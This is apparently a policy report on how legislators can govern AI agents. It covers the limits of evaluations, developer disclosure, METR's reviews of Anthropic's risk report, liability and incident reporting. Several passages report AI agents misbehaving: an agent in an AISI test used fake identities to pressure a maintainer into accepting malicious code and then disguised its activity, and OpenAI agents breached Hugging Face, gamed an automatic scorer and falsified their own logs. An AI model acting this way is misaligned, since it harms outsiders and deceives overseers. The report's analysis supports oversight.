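An agent that fails a test might pass with more computing or more attempts. In 2024, OpenAI showed that its o1 model's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose steadily as the model used more computing for each answer. An agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. An attacker needs only one success, so a low average score can be misleading.

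Some models are also too capable for the available tests to measure their limits. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

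Even correct test results can become outdated. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that plans for a biological attack were no more viable when made with language models than with the internet alone. Within three years, Illinois legislators heard that three leading companies had found their models could give meaningful help with a biological weapon.

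Tests before deployment can also miss changes that owners make to agents after release. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* rates autonomy from one to five. It places business agents at levels one to two while customers are designing them, but at three to five once they are in use. A test at the design stage would therefore examine a more closely supervised system than the deployed one. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 were released or had major updates in 2024 and 2025, so many test results must have gone out of date quickly. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, an assumption that suits agents badly.

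Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an evaluation is not proof of good behaviour elsewhere.

### What agent developers disclose

Leon Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index shows how little outsiders can learn about many of these products. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that they found no public information for 198 of these items, with the gaps concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework or compliance standard.

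The total of about 15% missing information includes easy items such as product features, so it may understate the gaps in harder ones. Staufer's more serious complaint is that many developers publish safety information about the underlying language model but little or nothing about the agent built on it. Testing the model alone doesn't show how the agent's planning, memory and tools affect its behaviour.

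The index covers only what is public or companies were willing to share, so a blank entry doesn't prove a company did no testing. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% had replied by publication, and the developers of four agents sent substantive comments.

Customers cannot always test a product themselves. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of an AI product. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. A smaller customer without lawyers on its staff might not have noticed the clause.

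### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The fullest public example of an outsider checking a developer's safety argument concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report addresses misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that serious misalignment was unlikely to have escaped notice, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from any that had.

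Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in training the models to behave well.

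They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR agreed that the risk is low, but this does not confirm Anthropic's safety case, because the agreement depends on limits in the models that Anthropic is working to remove. If the next model is much more capable, the main basis for calling the risk low will be weaker, and the review gives little reason to expect the safeguards to compensate.

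Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had more access for a November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but it could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to protect confidential information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence left out, so readers can at least judge how much they have to take on trust.

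On the separate danger of AI automating research, METR again agreed in July that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) had found that the same part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The repeated criticism suggests that the problem goes beyond one badly written document. Anthropic publishes more for outsiders to criticise than many developers do, so these reviews are no reason to think its competitors have better evidence.

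### When "before deployment" is too late

A test just before public release may come after the period that worries a developer most. On July 15, the date that Anthropic's August report covers, only the company's own staff used its most capable model. Anthropic also judged in the report that catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models was unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. This makes sense for misalignment, because a company's own agents may work on its code, its security and the training of its next model.

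Evaluators have begun to study AI agents used inside companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of such agents at four developers. Tests before release, by contrast, can be hurried. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

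Testing can also cause an incident, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Another example is the July test by AISI, a government institute whose job is to prevent such incidents. In the worst run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

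AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to escape. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, an instruction that had seemed unnecessary with earlier models. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

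The behaviour began on July 25, and nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has since tightened its rules on internet access and is adding live monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

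These precautions make tests less informative. An agent cut off from the internet cannot harm outsiders, but the test then shows less about what it would do when connected. Evaluators can reduce this problem by building better imitations of the internet and by allowing only certain connections. As agents become more capable, though, the most realistic tests will also be the most dangerous to run.

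### What a legislator can rely on

Evaluations support some claims much better than others.

| Claim about an agent | What a test before release can establish |
|---|---|
| It can do this task | One verified success is enough |
| It fails more often than another agent on these tasks | Possible with enough runs under the same conditions |
| It cannot do this task | Only for the tools and budget in the test |
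| It will fail in fewer than 1% of uses | Only if real use closely resembles the test |
| It is safe in use | Cannot be established by testing alone |

The first claim is the strongest because later failures do not cancel a success. Evaluators still have to check that the success was genuine, as engineers could with the software flaws that Claude Mythos found. Ho and colleagues warn that a model may have seen the test questions during training, and OpenAI's agents looked for answers on Hugging Face.

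An evaluator cannot call a system safe in use without knowing how people will connect it to other systems, what they will ask it to do, and whether it will behave as well with real power as it did in the test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to resist human control or take over. Good scores on the developers' own tests are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

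A legislature could therefore reasonably require developers to take measures such as protecting a model against theft once a test shows that it has a dangerous capability. But no current test can prove that an agent is safe, so if the law required developers to prove safety before release, the regulator would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

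## Should a legislature act on advance evidence or wait?

Tests cannot yet prove either that AI agents will cause a catastrophe or that they are safe, so a legislature that insists on proof could wait indefinitely. An international scientific review of AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments adopt early may be ineffective or unnecessary, but harm may occur while they wait for stronger evidence. The dilemma is worse for a technology that changes quickly, because a finding can go out of date before a legislature has used it, as RAND's 2023 study of biological attacks did.

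### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024 the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 others called for AI policy to be based on science and evidence. In their view, governments needed strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" measures against it. Bommasani was later a lead author of the California report, and all three leaders of that study were in a larger group that developed the argument in 2025.

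The 2025 group wanted evidence about AI to be credible and useful for a decision, but did not ask for the kind of proof that medicine expects. They observed that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses forecasts based on theory. They recommended a focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They also thought the field had hardly begun to develop ways of certifying evidence and reconciling conflicting studies.

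Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that setting too high a standard for it can keep it from being produced. Much of the evidence belongs to companies, which choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a good record can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

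Casper and colleagues also suspect that some demands for evidence are a delaying tactic. They compare a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco with a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and the two are hard to tell apart. They complain that five of the 2024 article's authors had industry ties it did not disclose. The 2025 version listed its authors' ties and warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to delay regulation. The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that a particular request for evidence is insincere, since an honest sceptic would use much the same words.

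### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules would supply the missing knowledge.

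They list 15 goals of this kind, including registering advanced models with the government, assessing their risks, recording how much computing developers use and reporting incidents. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. American states have since added several, such as published safety plans and, in Illinois, yearly audits.

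Bommasani's group recommended many of the same things in 2025. They wanted companies to test models before release and publish more about their safety practices, and governments to monitor harm after release. They also asked for legal protection for outside researchers, because many companies' terms of service forbid the methods researchers use to probe safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among researchers from many countries, likewise expects reporting by frontier developers to help research greatly.

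The remaining disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues would require outside assessments, while Bommasani's group would encourage them. They also emphasize substantive rules to different degrees, but neither group says how strong the evidence must be before a government may, for instance, forbid a model's release.

Casper and colleagues somewhat underestimate the drawbacks of process rules. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which is probably right for registering a model. But in July 2026, tests at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute led agents to attack or deceive outsiders, so a duty to test more would need rules on how to contain the tests. Companies also fear that their disclosures will be used to justify stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded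 policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. That is a good answer for the public, but companies would still have a motive to keep their records vague. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, but none of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted this idea.

### A worked example of acting and waiting

The following numbers are invented. A legislature is planning for 12 years and gives losses in every year equal weight. It puts the probability that a certain risk is real at 0.4. If the risk is real, there is a 5% chance each year of an accident that costs 100. A rule would cost 0.8 a year and halve the chance of an accident.

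If the risk is real, the expected loss is 5% of 100, or 5 a year, and the rule prevents half of it, or 2.5. The probability that the risk is real is 0.4, so the expected benefit is 0.4 × 2.5, or 1.0 a year. Subtracting the rule's cost of 0.8 leaves a net benefit of 0.2 a year. The table compares four choices with never having a rule.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | 12 × (1.0 − 0.8) | 2.4 |
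| Wait two years, learn the truth, and adopt the rule only if the risk is real | 0.4 × 10 × (2.5 − 0.8) | 6.8 |
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it after two years if the risk proves unreal | 2 × (1.0 − 0.8) + 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, and adopt the rule anyway | 10 × (1.0 − 0.8) | 2.0 |

Waiting is much better than a permanent rule if the legislature learns in the meantime whether the alarm was true, because it avoids the burden of an unnecessary rule. If the legislature learns nothing, waiting gives up two years of protection for no benefit. A rule that the legislature can repeal is best, since it protects people during those two years and imposes little burden if the alarm was false.

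Acting first leads waiting and learning by only 0.4, however, and that lead depends on the repeal happening. A useless rule that stayed in force for the other ten years would waste 8. The probability that the risk is unreal is 0.6, so the expected waste is 4.8 if repeal always fails. A one-in-twelve chance of failure is therefore enough to cancel the lead. But a legislature that waits can also fail to act once it knows the risk is real. If both kinds of failure are equally likely, acting first stays ahead. Congress passed no AI safety law in the four months after the Hugging Face attack, so a plan to wait should allow for the possibility that no action follows.

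The size of the possible loss matters too. If an accident causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the permanent rule is worth 110.4 and waiting to learn the truth is worth 96.8. With these numbers, the permanent rule is worth more than waiting once the loss exceeds 320. A legislature facing a possible catastrophe therefore has less reason to wait for certainty than one facing repeated database deletions, even if both risks are equally uncertain.

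Casper and colleagues' argument also applies to this example. If the probability is only 0.2, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.5 a year and costs 0.8, so its protection alone doesn't justify it. But suppose the legislature will learn the truth in two years only if the rule is in force. Those two years cost a net 0.6, and what the legislature learns is worth 0.2 × 10 × (2.5 − 0.8), or 3.4. Adopting the rule is then worth 2.8 more than never adopting it.

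Nobody has agreed on figures like these for AI. Casper and colleagues quote Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as saying that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, since there is no past data to check the estimate against. The example does not remove that difficulty, but it also depends on whether the legislature will learn anything by waiting and whether it could later change the law, which are both easier to judge than the probability.

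### When liability is enough

If a legislature waited, courts could still exert some control over agents by making companies pay for harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability is enough or whether rules set in advance are better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

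A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses part of this as a formula. A company spends an amount *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. It chooses *x* to make this total as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *h* is the harm, *y* is what the company owns and *q* is the chance that someone sues. A company that is certain to be sued and can pay in full has to count the whole harm, so it takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. For example, a company with $10 billion and a 50% chance of being sued will treat a potential harm of $100 billion as if it were $5 billion.

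Differences in knowledge partly favour liability for AI agents, since developers know their models better than a regulator does and businesses know what they have connected an agent to. A regulator without that information has to set one standard for everyone, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. But companies can misjudge the risk, as OpenAI did when it ran its July tests without monitoring. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether the usual legal test of foreseeable harm suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

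Most established companies could pay for a lost database, but even the richest could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that large firms as well as small ones can be "judgment-proof", meaning that they own too little to compensate their victims. Companies would not choose to insure against damages they could never be made to pay, but the law can require them to. Research on environmental liability suggests that such requirements can help. However, insurance may weaken a company's reason to take care unless the insurer can see how careful the company is. For AI agents, insurers would need much the same tests and disclosures that regulation would require.

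Escaping a lawsuit may be easier with agents than with most products. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI investigated itself. Someone running a freely downloadable model might never come forward. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) gives a standard remedy, which is to raise damages to make up for the harms that never lead to a payment. If only one harm in four does, courts should award four times the harm. But larger awards also make it more likely that the company cannot pay.

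Whether liability or regulation is cheaper to run depends on which companies it covers. Liability costs little until something goes wrong, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Supervising a few frontier developers would be much cheaper than inspecting every business that uses an agent.

These conditions suggest relying mainly on liability for ordinary losses and on rules set beforehand for catastrophes. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's related argument that losing control of an AI system makes its harm harder to limit afterwards but does not make its development harder to regulate beforehand. Shavell's model also shows that using both liability and rules is usually better than using either alone. The required standard can then be lower,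 because the threat of damages pushes the riskier companies to do more than the minimum. The Hawley-Murphy bill on liability would therefore complement safety rules, not replace them, but its details would matter. *Governing AI Agents* warns that if courts expect more care from specialised agents than from general ones, wealthy developers may avoid making specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies with less reliable products.

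### Waiting for a warning shot

Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, rejects the hope, held by some people who worry about AI, that a small disaster will persuade governments in time to prevent a large one. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, and thinks campaigners use this hope to avoid the harder work of persuasion. Elmore still describes the hope's appeal fairly. A shocking event can overcome denial, make AI a priority for people who already distrust the industry, and let everyone know that others have seen the same thing.

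The incident a legislature waits for may never come, or not in a useful form. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay, argues that an effective warning shot would have to be likely, happen early enough, make a strong impression, be sudden and surprising, and lead people to blame AI and turn against its further development. A policy would also have to be ready. The essay finds serious weaknesses in each candidate it examines. Scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began, so they might never establish that AI had helped someone design a virus. After a cyberattack on a power grid, governments might well buy more AI to defend themselves.

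That standard is very demanding, because the essay's aim is to stop the development of superintelligence, and stronger defences would not achieve that. Passing a law on AI agents requires much less. The attack on Hugging Face produced no general hostility to AI, but it led to bills on testing and liability. The essay is therefore better evidence against waiting for an event to halt AI development than against expecting incidents to affect ordinary legislation.

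People may also interpret the same event in opposite ways. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most of the public has moved on. In a comment quoted below Elmore's essay, the writer Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition stops short of the worst outcome, so some people see a narrow escape and others see proof that the danger was exaggerated. People have drawn both lessons from Cold War near misses. Party loyalty can also influence legislators more than the event does, as Chen and Kappelman found with mass shootings.

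*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, mentions a study in which sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%, even after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. The sceptics seem stubborn, but they may have expected the public to react so strongly that the remaining danger would be small. The post's author considers this explanation and is not convinced. People are also not very good at predicting how a disaster would change their own views.

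Even an event that everyone understood might leave companies with the same reasons to hurry. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt the winner and loser equally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 50 and that the first company to deploy exposes both to an expected loss of 60. The winner ends up with −10 and the loser with −60. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a company that expects its rival to deploy gains 50 by deploying first. The gain would still be 50 if the catastrophe were ten times worse, because both companies suffer it either way. Tan concludes that smaller disasters will not slow the race, since they do not change the prize.

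The conclusion depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan discusses an earlier model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two developers decide before the race begins and can both hold back if the danger is large enough. Actual behaviour falls between the two models. OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026 after incidents involving its own models, but each pause lasted no more than about two weeks.

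Tan would change the incentives by sharing the prize or making developers liable. In the model, liability alone would work only if it equaled the combined loss to both players from the catastrophe, which no company could pay. Tan argues that a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the threat of damages for survivable failures should discourage both kinds. The argument is reasonable, but what the company owns would still limit the deterrent, as in Shavell's formula.

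Tan's model also describes companies, not legislatures. An incident that leaves the race unchanged could still lead to a law that changes it, if someone has prepared one. Elmore's main argument is that campaigners will gain from a warning shot in proportion to the work they did beforehand. One reader, Stefan Torges, replied that political scientists do find that sudden shocks open opportunities, and gave ChatGPT as an example. He agreed that using those opportunities takes a lot of groundwork.

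*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* requires a warning shot to be unexpected, but Elmore thinks people must already know what the event would mean. These conditions are in some tension, though both can be met if people have heard the explanation and did not expect the event so soon. For example, Elmore had long studied whether machines could learn language but did not expect one to do it as soon as ChatGPT did.

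Preparation can fail when the event differs from the one people prepared for, as with the AI Kill Switch Act, which excluded events during testing. One solution is to agree in advance how to respond to a particular finding. Bommasani's group notes that fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use such "if-then" arrangements, which let people work together on the response even if they disagree about when the evidence will appear. A legislature could, for instance, pass a law now whose stricter duties begin only when an independent test finds a specified ability. The legislature would then depend less on how the public interpreted a disaster.

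### The case for restraint

Early rules can miss their target, as the EU's first draft of the AI Act did with ChatGPT and as Governor Newsom thought SB 1047 would. Hansen and colleagues reviewed supposed false alarms and found that few were actually false, but this only partly answers the objection, because a rule can address a real risk and still do little about it. A bad rule may also be hard to remove if companies that have paid to comply come to value it as an obstacle to new competitors.

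Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the most developed case for a different emphasis in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit the speed of that transformation. This builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet instead of treating it as a separate species.

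Kapoor and colleagues criticise both AI companies and many of the industry's opponents for assuming that everything depends on how capable the models are. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so rules for a few developers cannot be the only defence. They also criticise people who simply defend existing institutions, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. In their view, institutions need serious reform, and the most neglected protection against AI is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

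Legislators who accept this argument still have reason to act. Bommasani and Narayanan are also among those who want companies to disclose more. Slow adoption gives legislators time to deal with harms that depend on adoption, such as job losses, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents reached it directly from a test. Resilience also takes deliberate effort. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* notes how little governments have done since Covid-19 to prepare for another pandemic, even though stockpiles of protective equipment and wastewater monitoring would help whatever its cause.

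Still, resilience can be worth paying for even if the feared AI risk turns out to be unreal, which is true of few other measures. A hosting company that lets customers undo a deletion for 48 hours protects them from mistakes or sabotage by an AI agent, a hacker or a tired employee. A legislature could require safeguards like that without settling the disagreements about AI. These safeguards help much less against irreversible harm, such as the release of an engineered virus, which is where the case for acting on incomplete evidence is strongest.

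## Can small failures supply evidence before a large one?

AI agents also fail in small ways, and these failures can give legislators who distrust tests evidence before anyone is seriously harmed. An incident report describes a failure in real use, which a test can only imitate. Reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are especially valuable, but they help only if they reach people who can act on them.

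Aviation has the best-known system for learning from small failures, and it began after a missed warning. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

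### Confidential reports and independent investigators

The FAA responded by paying for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report anything that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes. Analysts remove identifying details, alert organisations that can fix the problem, and publish many of the reports in a database. The system receives roughly 10,000 reports a month and has collected more than 2.3 million.

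NASA runs the reporting system, although the FAA regulates aviation. The FAA expected that its power to punish people would discourage them from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. The regulation in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of the mistake from another source.

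The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975, investigates accidents. It can demand documents and testimony, and it publishes what it believes caused each accident. It then recommends changes but cannot order them or fine anyone. Separating the investigator from the regulator matters because the regulator may be part of the cause, as the FAA was when it approved the 737 MAX. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to an investigation, but the board writes the conclusions. The law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold what they know. Victims can still use the underlying facts.

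However, others can ignore the board's advice. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB recommended studying automatic controls that would stop a train if its driver missed a signal. Congress did not require them on main lines until October 2008, a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. Almost four decades of recommendations had not been enough to get the law passed, but because of them Congress knew which remedy to choose.

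### How much safer did reporting make flying?

Flying is far safer than it was in the 1970s, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from near-miss reports, because engines, simulators and collision warnings improved over the same years. NASA concedes that the number of accidents its reporting system has prevented is "unknowable", and points instead to what others did with the reports. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, and the reports contributed to a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight, as did a 1974 crash in which the pilots had been chatting during their approach.

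A rise in aviation incident reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. ACSF (2026), an air charter safety foundation, reviewed similar reports from charter flights and concluded that the data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. Incident reports should therefore help a regulator of AI agents decide what to investigate, but they would be poor evidence that agents in general were becoming safer.

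### What AI developers must report

California and the EU already require some reports, and New York will do so from January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A "critical safety incident": three kinds involve actual harm, and one involves a model deceiving its developer | The same definition | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
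| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk" |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, from January 2027 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice |
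| What becomes public | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An annual report by the office | No duty to publish reports |

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition as California and New York. The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems but has postponed the rules for them.

Most of these duties begin only after harm. California's definition covers the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if the theft leads to death or injury. The developer would know about the theft at once but might never learn what the thief did with the model.

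### Which duties covered the Hugging Face attack?

Only the California and EU rules were in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack against the definition that the three states share. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the three categories that require harm did not apply. The remaining category has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

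- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to produce such deception.
- It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the testing condition, because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability and had not set out to provoke deception. They were less sure it met the deception condition, since nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The increased risk of catastrophe seemed hardest to show. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, and that even if it did, the law would require little more than a date and a short summary.

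Investigators later found that the agents had tried to disguise their actions, which strengthens the case that they were being deceptive. But California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU, but the EU does not require an independent investigation. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

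The laws were even less suited to the events before the attack. In late May, about six weeks earlier, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Nearly the same interval separated the near miss at Dulles from the crash of TWA 514. But no one had been harmed, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report what it saw. A duty to report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI already had the information and failed to act on it in time. But it would at least have made someone write down what had happened and explain it to an official who could ask questions.

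Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that reveal something unexpected, show advanced ability in fields such as hacking or biology, or expose a failure of safeguards, even if no one was harmed. A company could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account later. Officials could update the list of reportable events and investigate serious ones. The proposal also covers models that only the developer's own staff use.

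Bommasani and colleagues advised California to begin with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it after regular reviews. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems in areas such as medicine, transport and cybersecurity. They similarly concluded that mandatory reports should at first cover only severe events, because vague criteria produce inconsistent reports that can overwhelm an agency.

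A definition can be narrow without requiring a catastrophe, so this advice need not conflict with Arnold and Llerena's. For example, "an agent entered an outsider's computer system without permission" describes one kind of event, which an engineer can usually recognise without judging whether the agent was deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe had grown. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident, the Medicare breach and the break-ins by Anthropic's models, but not the message board incident in May. A useful list would therefore also need to include agents that get out of a test environment.

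### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. This corrected part of the explanation that had circulated in July, which was that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks made impossible by an unintended flaw in the test. A company that knew only the early account might protect its answer files but leave impossible tasks in its tests.

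The agents had also learned to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, an agent had substituted one command for another, so the log showed something the agent had not done. All of these cases were small experiments.

The investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The researchers planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board and provided 1,196 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. The additional transcripts led the researchers to revise and expand their report considerably. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the unreleased model that was most involved or search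 OpenAI's systems themselves.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how far the security breach extended, although The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that credentials on four other platforms had been compromised. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in a private version. The investigators said they had noted every important removal in the text.

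METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. Still, an investigator with a legal right to the records would not have had to worry about being invited back. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts called in September for a new federal agency to investigate such incidents.

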